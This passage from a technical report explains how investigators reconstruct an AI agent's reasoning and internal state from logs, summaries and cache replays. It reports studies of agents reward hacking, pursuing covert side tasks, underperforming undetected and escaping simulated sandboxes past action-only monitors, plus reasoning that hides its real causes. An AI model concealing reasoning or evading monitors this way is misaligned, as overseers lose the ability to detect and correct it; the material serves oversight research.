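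A summarizer also shortens the progress notes that newer Claude models write between tool calls, normally to a sentence or two. The models write fewer of these notes at high effort and in long chains of tool calls, which are the runs that are hardest to follow. When a response stops early, the block may contain only the stock sentence "This part of the response was interrupted before it finished."

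Summaries can also come back empty. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reported a single o3 response with 12 empty summaries. Another received summary text for about half of GPT-5's reasoning items. A reply that appears to come from OpenAI staff said o3's omissions were known and expected, particularly when the request includes tools, as an agent's requests nearly always do. OpenAI improved the process for GPT-5, but a later post in the thread reports empty summaries from GPT-5.2. When a summary is empty, only the reasoning token count shows whether the model used 30 tokens of reasoning or 3,000.

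In older logs, a reader can make the opposite mistake and take full reasoning for a summary. According to Anthropic's documentation for the first Claude 4 models, quoted in the forum discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, only about 5% of thought processes were long enough to trigger summarization, and developers saw the rest in full. A short thinking text in a log from mid-2025 may therefore be the reasoning itself.

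### Comparisons with the original reasoning

Almost no studies directly compare commercial summaries with the reasoning text they summarize. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) report that the reasoning text they recovered from commercial models was more detailed than the providers' summaries. This qualitative finding doesn't show how much or what kind of content the summaries left out. Even a ratio of lengths would be a crude measure, because reasoning is often repetitive. If a summarizer cut the invented run's 8,000 reasoning tokens to 1,600, the summary might keep every idea and drop only the repetition, or it might describe routine checks and leave out the plan.

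Without the original reasoning, a researcher can easily blame the model for something the summarizer did. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests whether models can tell if a statement follows from a long list of facts and rules. Its error analysis uses summaries for GPT-5.5 and the full reasoning for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. For GPT-5.5, 14 cases had a final answer with no reasoning and 15 had a vague or incomplete proof. The paper counts these as evidence that the model's reasoning did not match its derivation, but they may only show that the summaries were poor. The DeepSeek result is more reliable because it comes from the model's own text, which claimed for 97 of 100 provable statements that some condition was unsupported when it was in the prompt.

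Anyone running an open-weight model can keep both the full reasoning and its summary, but there seems to be no published test of a provider-style summarizer on such models. The closest evidence is the MEMENTO experiment described earlier, in which accuracy fell when the model could use only the text of its summaries. The model wrote those summaries for its own use, so a summary written for human readers would probably preserve even less of what the model needs.

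An operator could run the missing test. They would take a hundred stretches of reasoning from an open-weight model, list the files, doubts and abandoned plans in each, have another model summarize them and count what survives. Let $m$ be the share that survives, and let $p$ be the probability, before reading the summary, that the reasoning contained some item $X$. If the summarizer never invents anything, then

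$$P(X \text{ in } R \mid X \text{ not in } Z) = \frac{p(1-m)}{1-pm}$$

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent considered the clock. If only a fifth of such items survive in the summary, a summary that doesn't mention the clock lowers that chance to 26%. If nine tenths survive, it falls to 4%. A summary that does mention the clock is far more informative. Even with $m$ at one fifth, and a 1% chance that the summarizer would mention the clock when the agent hadn't considered it, the probability rises to about 90%.

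### Readers with and without the reasoning

Several groups have measured what reasoning text adds by giving one reader only an agent's actions and another reader both the actions and the reasoning. The readers, usually language models called monitors, have to decide whether the agent misbehaved. The difference in their accuracy shows how much a log without the reasoning leaves out that would help with that decision.

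*CoT Monitoring* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) described a coding agent assigned to fix a small code repository. Its reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) exposed reward hacking, which means getting a check to pass without doing the intended work. In December 2025, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) turned this approach into a suite with three kinds of test. The reader has to detect that a change to the input affected the agent's behavior, work out how the agent reached its result, or recognize some property of the result. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that readers who saw only actions and outputs did far worse than readers who saw the reasoning. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor, so a log's reader probably misses most at the steps with the highest counts of hidden tokens.

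*Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) shows that the gap depends on the task. It uses SHADE-Arena, in which agents work on an ordinary task and secretly pursue a second one. In its tests with GPT-5.2, a monitor that saw only the actions did little better than chance. On a version in which the agent operates a computer, the same kind of monitor did moderately well because the low-level commands revealed the risky operations.

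*A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) studied 1,095 reward hacks on command-line coding tasks. About 77% were recognizable from the commands and their output. The other 23% were caught by a monitor that saw the agent's reasoning but missed by a different monitor that did not. This share was 34% among hacks in which the agent did hollow or partial work and 9% among those in which it tampered with something. Deleting a requirement leaves less of a trail than replacing a program. The overall share ranged from about 10% to 44%, depending on the monitor and threshold.

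An average over all cases can hide this difference. Shiromani and Richter cite an earlier result on the same dataset, where removing the reasoning lowered a monitor's score only from 0.97 to 0.92 (0.5 is chance). They also cite a study in which withholding the reasoning improved a monitor's accuracy. They use "reasoning" to mean the text the agent wrote at each step, which can differ from its hidden thinking. Many logs contain this text, so the 23% does not directly estimate what the hidden thinking would add.

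The UK AI Security Institute tested a monitor that reads only actions and published the results in December 2026. The figures here come from 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Agents tried to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and the institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex operations. These results show that a record of actions is becoming less adequate by itself, but they don't show how many of the escapes a reader of the reasoning would have caught.

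An operator who can't get the hidden reasoning might ask the agent to reason in its visible messages instead. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compares visible and hidden reasoning in six models and finds that they differ in how they check results and backtrack. In one experiment, models that knew about the monitor tried to underperform without being detected. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 47% of the time when it reasoned in visible output and 8% of the time when it reasoned in hidden thinking.

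### Reasoning that omits its own causes

Even the full reasoning can leave out what caused a decision. Researchers usually test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favors option B. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

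Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to someone's opinion and only 35.5% for those that appealed to consistency. In a separate keyword count, about 87.5% of reasoning texts contained an acknowledgment of the hint, but only about 28.6% of visible answers did, so a log containing only answers would omit most of these acknowledgments. The exact rates are uncertain, because three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 points apart.

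When the log has only a summary, the reader learns of an influence with probability $am$, where $a$ is the probability that the reasoning acknowledges the influence and $m$ is the probability that the summary preserves the acknowledgment. With Young's range for $a$ and an assumed $m$ of one half, the reader learns of the influence between 20% and 45% of the time.

Reasoning can be wrong even when there is no hint and no attempt to hide anything. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses grade-school math problems whose steps can be verified, and finds that correct answers often come with invalid reasoning, more often on harder problems. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds that models tend to be less certain of an answer when it depends heavily on steps other than the ones that should support it, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.88. An agent's stated reasons therefore deserve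 the least trust on close decisions, which are often the ones an investigator cares about.

Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, reply that reasoning text doesn't have to be complete to be useful. They add that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, so on those tasks some of the reasoning it relies on has to appear in the text.

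Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, provide a test of the first point. A second model sees a question and an agent model's answer, then predicts the agent model's answer to a related question, for example about a patient who differs only in genetic risk. It does this with and without the original reasoning. If $a_{\text{cot}}$ and $a_{\text{no}}$ are its accuracies in the two conditions, the normalized gain is

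$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

For three small open-weight models, the gain was between 29.8% and 38.4%. The models sometimes gave different answers to the same question, so no predictor could have gained more than 64% to 73%. The reasoning therefore provided roughly half of the attainable gain, which supports the reply.

In the same experiment, when the change to the question altered the model's answer, the reasoning made predictions 2 to 3 points worse, although a perfect predictor would have gained 6 to 10. The reasoning helped predict that a model would keep its answer, but it was misleading about what would change that answer. This weakness matters to an investigator who asks whether the agent would have edited a different file if the error message had been different.

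The argument from necessity is getting weaker as models improve. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved math problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while no model the institute had tested before got past about 6 minutes. Models are also gaining control over what they write. OpenAI once welcomed their lack of control in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The institute's newer tests show that recent models are better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) see both trends at OpenAI and expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In the institute's technical report,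 *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some properties that make agents monitorable are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

Incomplete reasoning is still informative, then, but the experiments with older models probably overstate how much a reader can learn from the newest ones.

### Being part of the state and describing it

Reasoning text is still part of the agent's state if later tokens depend on it, whether the text is true or false.

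Suppose the developer's request in the invented run includes the remark "probably the session timeout", and this remark makes the model settle on the timeout. In its hidden reasoning, the model doesn't mention the remark and attributes its conclusion to the error message. This explanation is false, but it is now in the context. The model attends to it while writing the edit, and a different sentence might have led to a different edit. Anyone who wants to rebuild the state therefore needs the false sentence word for word, because a corrected version would explain the conclusion more accurately but change the model's input.

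In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), Li, Damianou and colleagues inserted flawed steps into the middle of the reasoning of Qwen 3-4B, a small open-weight model, and tracked an internal signal that distinguishes safe from unsafe requests. The model had not written these steps, so they could not be a faithful record of its computation. They still shifted the signal for many steps afterward in hard cases, though in easy cases the effect was small and soon faded. Li and colleagues had selected the hard cases because errors in the reasoning changed the outcome there, so some internal effect was to be expected, but its persistence is a new finding.

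The easy cases show that inserted text can be in a model's context and still have little effect on its output. When a model nearly ignores its reasoning, leaving that reasoning out of the log loses little predictive information.

A summary, by contrast, never reaches the agent, so its accuracy has no effect on the agent's next step. If a developer adds text to an empty thinking block and sends the block back, Anthropic's server ignores the added text.

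| Text | Can the agent's next step depend on it? | How well does it describe the computation? |
|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning | Yes, while it stays in the context | Often incomplete, sometimes false |
| Provider's summary | No | Limited by the reasoning and by what the summarizer dropped |
| Progress note, in full | Yes, while it stays in the context | Unknown; the model wrote it for the person watching |
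| Explanation the agent gives when asked later | Only steps after the explanation | Unknown; the model may not reproduce its earlier reasoning |

### What a summary can support

A summary is good evidence that something was in the reasoning and poor evidence that something was not. It can suggest why the agent acted, but an investigator should look for support elsewhere before relying on that explanation. For the invented run, with a summary that mentions only the expired token, this means:

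| Claim about the run | Confidence from the summary alone | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning discussed the expired token. | High | The original text |
| The agent edited `auth.py` because of the expired token. | Moderate | Runs with that evidence removed |
| The agent was sure of its diagnosis. | Low | The original text, or many continuations from the same point |
| The agent never considered the clock. | Low | The original text |
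| The developer's remark about the timeout had no influence. | Very low | Runs without the remark |

Confidence in the third and fourth claims should also depend on how much the summarizer cut. If a 600-token summary of 3,000 tokens of reasoning doesn't mention the clock, that is some evidence that the agent spent little time on it, but the same omission from a 40-token summary is hardly evidence at all. A reader has to compare the two lengths for each call separately, because a detailed summary of one step can make a log look well documented even when the summary of the step that mattered is empty.

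## Recomputing caches and activations from recorded tokens

Anyone who has all the tokens and the weights can recompute a run's key-value cache and activations. They usually have to, because the original cache is rarely kept for more than a day after the run. The new values differ slightly from the old ones, and some serving software alters the cache in ways that can't be seen in the text.

### The cache during a run

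During the first call of the invented run, the server fills the cache with entries for the 12,000 input tokens and the 3,150 tokens the model generates. The second request contains everything so far plus the output of the login test. If the server still has the cache for the beginning of that prompt (the prefix), it loads the cache and processes only the tokens that follow.

Providers have rules about where a stored prefix can end. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI by default ends it after the latest user message or group of tool results. An example in Anthropic's *Prompt caching* follows the same pattern: a request stores its own content but not the model's response. If every lookup in the invented run succeeds, the server does this much work on the input:

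| Call | Input tokens | Read from the cache | Newly processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 |
| 2 | 16,150 | 12,000 | 4,150 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 16,150 | 3,450 |
| 4 | 21,800 | 19,600 | 2,200 |

The 4,150 new tokens in the second call include the 3,150 that the model generated in the first. Under these rules, the server computes keys and values for those 3,150 tokens twice, once while generating them and again when they appear in the next prompt. A hosted agent's ordinary run therefore already recomputes part of its state from recorded tokens, and an investigator does the same for the whole history.

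The lifetime of a stored prefix depends on the provider, the model and a setting:

| Service | Shorter setting | Longer setting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | At least 30 minutes | At least 12 hours |
| OpenAI, older models | Usually 5 to 10 minutes without use, at most an hour | Typically about 30 minutes, at most 24 hours |
| Anthropic | 5 minutes | 1 hour |

Reusing a prefix can keep it cached for longer. On its recent models, OpenAI guarantees at least another 30 minutes after each use, although this doesn't restart a 12-hour period. Anthropic restarts its default five-minute limit at the beginning of each request, so if a response takes four minutes to generate, the next request has about one minute to arrive. If the login test takes 40 minutes, the cache may be gone on either company's default setting, in which case the server has to process all 16,150 tokens of the second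 prompt. The developer then pays more and waits longer, but the agent continues from the same state, apart from rounding differences.

A cache can also move between kinds of storage. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, says the longer setting moves keys and values to storage next to the graphics processors (GPUs) when memory is full. Clark (2025), in *Is Implicit Caching Prompt Retention?*, an article for the model marketplace OpenRouter, describes three levels of storage: the GPU's own memory, the host computer's memory and solid-state drives. According to Clark, the drives should hold only the tensors (arrays of numbers) and a one-way hash of the prompt, a short code that the server can use to identify a matching prompt but not to rebuild its text.

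OpenAI likewise says that its cache stores the key-value tensors, not the tokens, and keeps them for at most 24 hours. For customers with a zero-retention agreement, Anthropic keeps the tensors and hashes in memory and deletes them promptly after they expire. The cached data has usually been deleted by the time someone investigates a failed run.

The log can still record cache use, because both companies report how many input tokens they read from the cache. If the fourth call reported 12,000 cached tokens instead of 19,600, the prompt may have changed somewhere after the first 12,000. Anthropic notes that dropping a thinking block changes the prefix from that block onward. Expired entries or a request that reached a different machine would also lower the count, so a low count alone doesn't establish that the prompt changed.

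### The replay procedure

In a replay, the model processes the recorded history without choosing any tokens itself. For an open-weight model, the procedure is as follows:

1. Obtain the exact token IDs of every prompt and every output, in order.
2. If the log has only text, rebuild the IDs by putting the messages through the same version of the chat template and then through the model's tokenizer.
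3. Load the same weights, along with any adapter (a small set of extra weights that some operators add to customize a model).
4. Match the number format of the weights, activations and cache, and use the same inference program and settings, if possible on the same type of GPU.
5. Feed the recorded tokens through the model in one prefill, saving the vectors at the layers of interest and the probabilities at each position.
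6. Compare those probabilities with the recorded tokens. A long series of tokens that the model considers very unlikely suggests a mistake in one of the earlier steps.

A replay takes less computing time than the original run because the model can process the recorded tokens together (prefill) instead of generating them one at a time (decoding). *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for checking that a provider ran the model it advertised, notes that prefill often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as decoding.

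A single prefill is enough only if each prompt begins with the entire previous prompt and response. Many agents break this pattern. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) explains that the default templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2, two families of open-weight reasoning models, remove any reasoning that comes before the latest user message. Some harnesses send terminal output as user messages, so the template removes the reasoning that led to each command once the command's result arrives. The investigator then needs a separate prefill for each call, using that call's original prompt.

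A replay is most likely to go wrong when it rebuilds the token IDs from text. A tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, but a model can generate that text as a different sequence of tokens. In LMSYS's example, a model generates "Hel" and "lo" as two tokens, and the tokenizer later encodes the stored word "Hello" as one. Tool calls can also change the text itself, because the harness typically parses them into structured data and the template converts them back into text. The model may have written compact JSON, while the template puts a space after every comma and colon.

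vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* adds that some parsers correct invalid JSON along the way. A log can therefore show a well-formed tool call where the model made an error. The same post, from the makers of a widely used inference program, warns that different frameworks use different templates for the same model.

*T1* (2026), which describes a method for training agents to work in a terminal, points out that one changed token ID affects every later position, just as a missing token does. In the invented run, an extra space in the first tool call would be enough to cause this.

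*How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) decoded and re-encoded the outputs of four models on addition and grade-school math to measure how often text fails to convert back to the same tokens. Up to 5.2% of the outputs changed, but at most 0.08% of the tokens did. At the 0.08% rate, about 7 of the 8,700 tokens generated in the invented run would change. The test covered short math answers, not reformatted tool calls or missing reasoning, so the error rate for a real agent's log could be considerably higher.

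Dong and Qin also tested whether such changes affect a model. They split about one token in 25 without altering the text, then trained a small model on both versions. The difference between the resulting weight updates was 0.556 times the difference between updates from two different batches of examples. They split tokens at a far higher rate than they found in practice, but the result shows that different encodings of the same text affect a model differently.

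An operator can avoid the problem by saving the token IDs during the run. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM returns them for both the prompt and the output if the request sets `return_token_ids` to true. LMSYS's training framework, Miles, keeps one growing list of IDs for each run and tokenizes only new messages. Someone without the IDs can at least compare the number of tokens in the rebuilt prompt with the input count in the usage record. If the two differ, the rebuilt prompt is wrong, but a wrong prompt can also have the same number of tokens as the original.

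An outsider can't recompute a commercial model's caches and activations. *Polar* (2026), another system for training agents, notes that providers may return text, JSON or reasoning fields, whereas a replay needs token IDs. According to the documentation for Agent Lightning, a training framework from Microsoft, OpenAI's public interface exposes token counts and log-probabilities but not IDs. Even with the IDs of the visible text, the outsider would lack the hidden reasoning, any hidden system message and the weights.

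| What a replay needs | Open-weight model, IDs in the log | Open-weight model, only text in the log | Commercial model, customer's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token IDs | Exact | Approximate, if the text is complete | Incomplete |
| Chat template | Not needed | Needed in the right version | Held by the provider |
| Weights and adapters | Available if the operator kept them | Available if the operator kept them | Held by the provider |
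| Number format and settings | In the operator's server configuration | In the operator's server configuration | Held by the provider |

The provider can follow the same steps if it can decrypt the reasoning and still has that version of the model. Most companies will not send their weights to an auditor, so an auditor with a commercial log should ask the provider to run the replay.

### Why the numbers vary

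Two runs of the same model on the same tokens can give slightly different activations, because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but a model adds up thousands of products at every layer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives a list of eight numbers that has 102 different sums, depending on the order of addition.

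The order changes with the batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. With one request, the server may divide the sum between two of the GPU's processing units, which compute $(a+b)+(c+d)$. With four requests, there is enough work to keep both units busy without dividing any sum, so a single unit computes each sum as $((a+b)+c)+d$.

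Running a model twice on the same tokens can give different results, mainly because the batch of requests it processes together changes. The batch depends on other customers' requests, which no single user can see or record. Many people had blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel processing units finish, but Thinking Machines, an AI company, showed that this isn't the main cause. Multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time, and a model's whole forward pass also gives the same result if the batch is the same.

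Caching can change the order of addition too. In another example from Thinking Machines, the software processes tokens in blocks of 32. If it handles 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones separately, it needs five blocks, but all 128 together fill exactly four. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) lists prefix caching and changing batch sizes as reasons its inference program gave varying outputs at temperature zero. Anthropic tells developers that a response is identical with or without prompt caching. Unless its servers control the order of addition, this can be true only up to rounding. The same effect makes a replay differ from the original run, since the replay processes in one pass the tokens that the agent generated one at a time.

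To see how much the rounding matters, Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

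Thinking Machines then replaced the standard GPU routines, called kernels, with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with an 8-billion-weight model, generating 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

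*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) finds a larger slowdown on busy servers and tries to reduce it. In one test, a server processed 11 requests at once, only one of which needed a reproducible output. Batch-invariant kernels slowed all of them, and the total speed fell from 931 to about 415 tokens per second. *LLM-42* instead generates tokens with the fast kernels, then replays them in fixed-size windows so that the order of addition is always the same. If the replay produces a different token, the system goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests never needed this correction.

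Zhao and colleagues measured throughput losses of up to 74% from batch-invariant kernels. Their system, CoRun, avoids most of this loss by controlling the batch instead of the kernels. It runs each request's prefill alone and pads every decoding batch to one fixed size with dummy entries. In one test, a decoding step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard software, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun.

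None of these methods guarantees that an investigator can reproduce the numbers a year later. Zhao and colleagues promise identical outputs only for the same weights, sampling parameters, hardware and software, with the model divided among GPUs in the same way. An operator who wants exact reproduction has to record all of this and keep the same type of hardware available.

Mixture-of-experts models can vary for another reason. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Karvonen and colleagues note that when experts have limited capacity, a token's route can depend on other requests in the batch. The layer-by-layer argument given earlier does not hold in that case, because the tokens of one run do not determine its activations even with perfect arithmetic. Miles saves the router's choices along with the token IDs, and a log could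 do the same.

### Regenerating a run and replaying it

Rounding matters far more when the model regenerates a run than when it processes the recorded tokens. Gond and colleagues sent 350 requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first one at a time and then in changing batches, and compared the two outputs for each request. The outputs commonly matched for hundreds of tokens before differing, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, most pairs diverged almost immediately because each token influences all the later ones.

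In a replay, the recorded token replaces the model's choice at every position, so a disagreement at one token does not change the context of the next. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model's choice matches the recorded token with probability $p$ at every position, independently of the others. The probability of regenerating $n$ tokens exactly is

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ match}) = p^n$$

With $p = 0.999$ and the 8,700 generated tokens of the invented run, this is about 1 in 6,000. Under the same assumption, a replay would disagree with the record at about 9 of the 8,700 positions.

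Karvonen and colleagues tested this kind of replay on three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion weights, collecting about a million output tokens for each configuration. They recorded the random seed as well as the tokens so the replay could repeat each random draw. More than 98% of the tokens matched, and where they differed, there were usually only two or three candidates for the token. The original runs used different GPUs and different ways of dividing the model among them.

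They also compared activations. If $a$ is a vector from the original run and $\hat a$ the corresponding vector from the replay, they multiply both by the same random matrix $P$, which shortens them, and compute

$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat a \rVert$$

Ordinary rounding should make $d$ small, and a wrong configuration should make it larger. Some providers save money by rounding a model's weights to 4 bits. After only two tokens, $d$ distinguished such a model from the correct one almost perfectly, so the altered weights affected $d$ much more than ordinary rounding did.

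For Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, replacing vLLM with Hugging Face's inference software produced differences about as large as those from storing the cache in 8-bit numbers, even though both programs were supposed to implement the same model faithfully. Anyone who replays a log to study activations should use the program that ran the agent, or first check on other runs how much the two programs' results differ.

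Differences of this size are acceptable for most questions about activations, but they matter when the model gave two options nearly equal probability. Suppose the developer ran the agent at temperature zero, and at the start of the file name in its edit command the model gave `auth.py` 50.1% and another file 49.9%. In a different batch, the agent could have edited the other file. A replay recovers the probabilities at every step, so it reveals such close decisions. An investigator who finds one should be careful about reading a deep motive into the edit.

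A replay does not prove that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write any text, run the model over it and save the activations, and a later replay would match them perfectly. If someone added a sentence about the session timeout to the log of the invented run, the replay would produce activations for that sentence too.

A recorded seed makes this kind of forgery much harder. The checker can use it to work out which token the model should have drawn at each position, and an invented sentence will usually contain several tokens that don't match. Without the seed, the checker can only calculate how probable the text was, and detecting some misconfigurations that way takes five to ten times as many samples.

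Regenerating the run shows what else the model might do from the same starting point. If a second run edits a different file, the log could still be accurate, because both edits may have been likely. If ten new runs all edit `auth.py`, the choice probably wasn't due to chance. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which supposedly deterministic runs of hosted models gave task scores up to 70% apart, so a single new run is weak evidence either way. An exact match between a new run and the log is strong evidence that the log is complete and unaltered, but an operator can expect one only with deterministic software and the original setup.

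### When the cache no longer matches the text

All of this assumes that the cache matches what processing the recorded text from the beginning would produce. But some serving software discards or alters cache entries without changing the text, and some removes text without updating the entries that depend on it.

Eviction is the most common case in research on long contexts. To save memory, the software keeps a fixed number of cache entries and discards the ones it scores as least important. *MomentKV* (2026) describes the discarded entries as permanently erased, with attention distributing its weight over the rest. A tool result can therefore be in the log, and even in the prompt, while the model no longer has access to some of the result's tokens.

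*Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) gives a formula for the immediate effect. Let $o$ be the output of one attention head before the eviction, $v_i$ the value of the evicted token and $\alpha_i$ the weight it had received. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the output afterward is

$$o_{-i} = \frac{o - \alpha_i v_i}{1-\alpha_i}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad o_{-i} - o = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(o - v_i)$$

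The output moves by about 1% of the distance between $o$ and $v_i$ if the token had 1% of the weight, and by the whole distance if it had half. Evicting a token that the model barely uses therefore barely changes the output at that step, but the token's weight may be different later. *Make Each Token Count* (2026) observes that many tokens are useful only during one phase of a text, and that an evicted token can't return to the cache. An agent might ignore a line of the test output for 2,000 tokens, then need it when choosing the fix.

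Replaying such a run with a full cache would give the model information it had lost. If the software used a fixed rule, such as keeping the first few tokens and the most recent 4,000, an investigator can apply the same rule in the replay. If it scored entries by their content, its choices are harder to reproduce, because rounding can decide which of two entries with similar scores it discards. A log of such a run should include the positions of the evicted tokens and the time of each eviction.

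Compressed entries stay in the cache with less precision. Karvonen and colleagues measured the effect of storing keys and values as 8-bit numbers. With minor changes like this, over 95% of the generated tokens often still matched the reference. For two of their models, they typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect the compression from text alone, but they detected it much sooner from activations. Someone who replays the run with an uncompressed cache would therefore get most tokens right but still have measurably wrong activations. Applying the same compression during the replay solves the problem if the server's settings are in the log.

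A cache can also combine pieces that the server computed separately. Suppose a company computes the keys and values for its coding manual once, then inserts them into every prompt that needs the manual. The tokens in the prompt are the same as if the model had read the manual there, but above the lowest layer the cached entries depend on the text that preceded the manual when the server computed them. Replaying the full prompt would make them depend on the developer's request instead. To reproduce the original state, the investigator has to know which pieces the server reused and in what context it computed them.

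The opposite problem arises when software deletes text but keeps cache entries that the model computed from it. *KVEraser* (2026) considers a single passage cut from the middle of a context. The entries before the passage remain valid because, under causal attention, they never depended on it, but the entries after it are contaminated. In the invented run, the first tool result occupies 1,000 tokens, and another 5,650 tokens of input follow it in the final prompt. If the server removed the tool result and kept the rest of the cache, the entries for all 5,650 tokens could still contain traces of the test output, and someone reading the current text would not know it had been there.

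The exact remedy is to reprocess the 5,650 later tokens without the deleted passage. This takes more computation than the length of the deletion suggests, so *KVEraser* looks for an approximation that takes less. The information left in the old cache can be important, as the drop in accuracy in the MEMENTO experiment showed. An investigator who replays only the surviving text would lose that information without noticing and might conclude that the agent had less information than it did. Recomputing also doesn't change the wording of later messages, including anything the agent copied from the deleted passage.

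Commercial prompt caches avoid these mismatches between requests by requiring an exact match. OpenAI reuses a stored prefix only if all the rendered text before its endpoint is the same, and Anthropic requires the text and images to be 100% identical. When the developer edits an old tool result or the server compacts the history, the model must reprocess everything from the first change onward. Even a different order of JSON keys can prevent reuse when the content is the same, and Anthropic warns that some programming languages don't keep that order stable.

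Even with exact matching, a provider's servers may evict or compress cache entries within a single request, and a customer's log would not show either. Before relying on a replay of a commercial model, an auditor should ask the provider whether its servers discard, compress or reuse cache entries in any way that the prompt alone does not determine.

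## Checking for reasoning that never becomes text

The replay procedure assumes that every step of a model's reasoning ended in a token. Some experimental models instead use latent reasoning, where intermediate steps don't produce tokens. In one design, the software skips the choice of a token and passes a vector directly to the next step. In another, the model runs the same layers many times before it writes each token. A log from such a model can contain every word the model produced but none of the intermediate steps.

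### Continuous thought

In an ordinary model, the top vector serves only to choose a token, and that token becomes the next input. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, cut out this detour. Their method, Coconut (from "chain of continuous thought"), feeds the top vector itself back in as the next input. With $x$ for the prompt and $F$ for the model, the process is

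$$h_t = F(x, z_1, \dots, z_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the top vector at the last position and the $z$'s are the continuous thoughts. The first one, $z_1 = g(h_0)$, comes from the prompt alone. In Coconut, $g$ leaves the vector unchanged. After a fixed number of steps, often six in published experiments, the model returns to ordinary tokens and writes its answer. Special markers open and close the latent stretch.

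A pretrained model has never received its own top vector as an input, so it has to learn to use one. Hao and colleagues started with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and trained it on problems with written reasoning. They replaced the first written step with one or two continuous thoughts, trained the model again, replaced the second step, and continued until no written steps were left. At each stage they scored the model only on the remaining text, so a vector had to help predict the text that followed but didn't have to mean the same as the step it replaced.

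They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on ProsQA, which asks whether a chain of "every A is a B" statements connects two invented concepts:

| How GPT-2 was trained | GSM8K accuracy | ProsQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, but no vectors in place of the removed steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
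| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

Coconut was less accurate than written reasoning on arithmetic but much more accurate on the logic puzzles, and it used about a third as many steps on both. Training in stages was essential, since a model trained directly on the final format did no better than one trained on answers alone. As the third row shows, removing the written steps in stages gave nearly the same accuracy on ProsQA without any continuous thoughts, so the training schedule could account for most of the gain.

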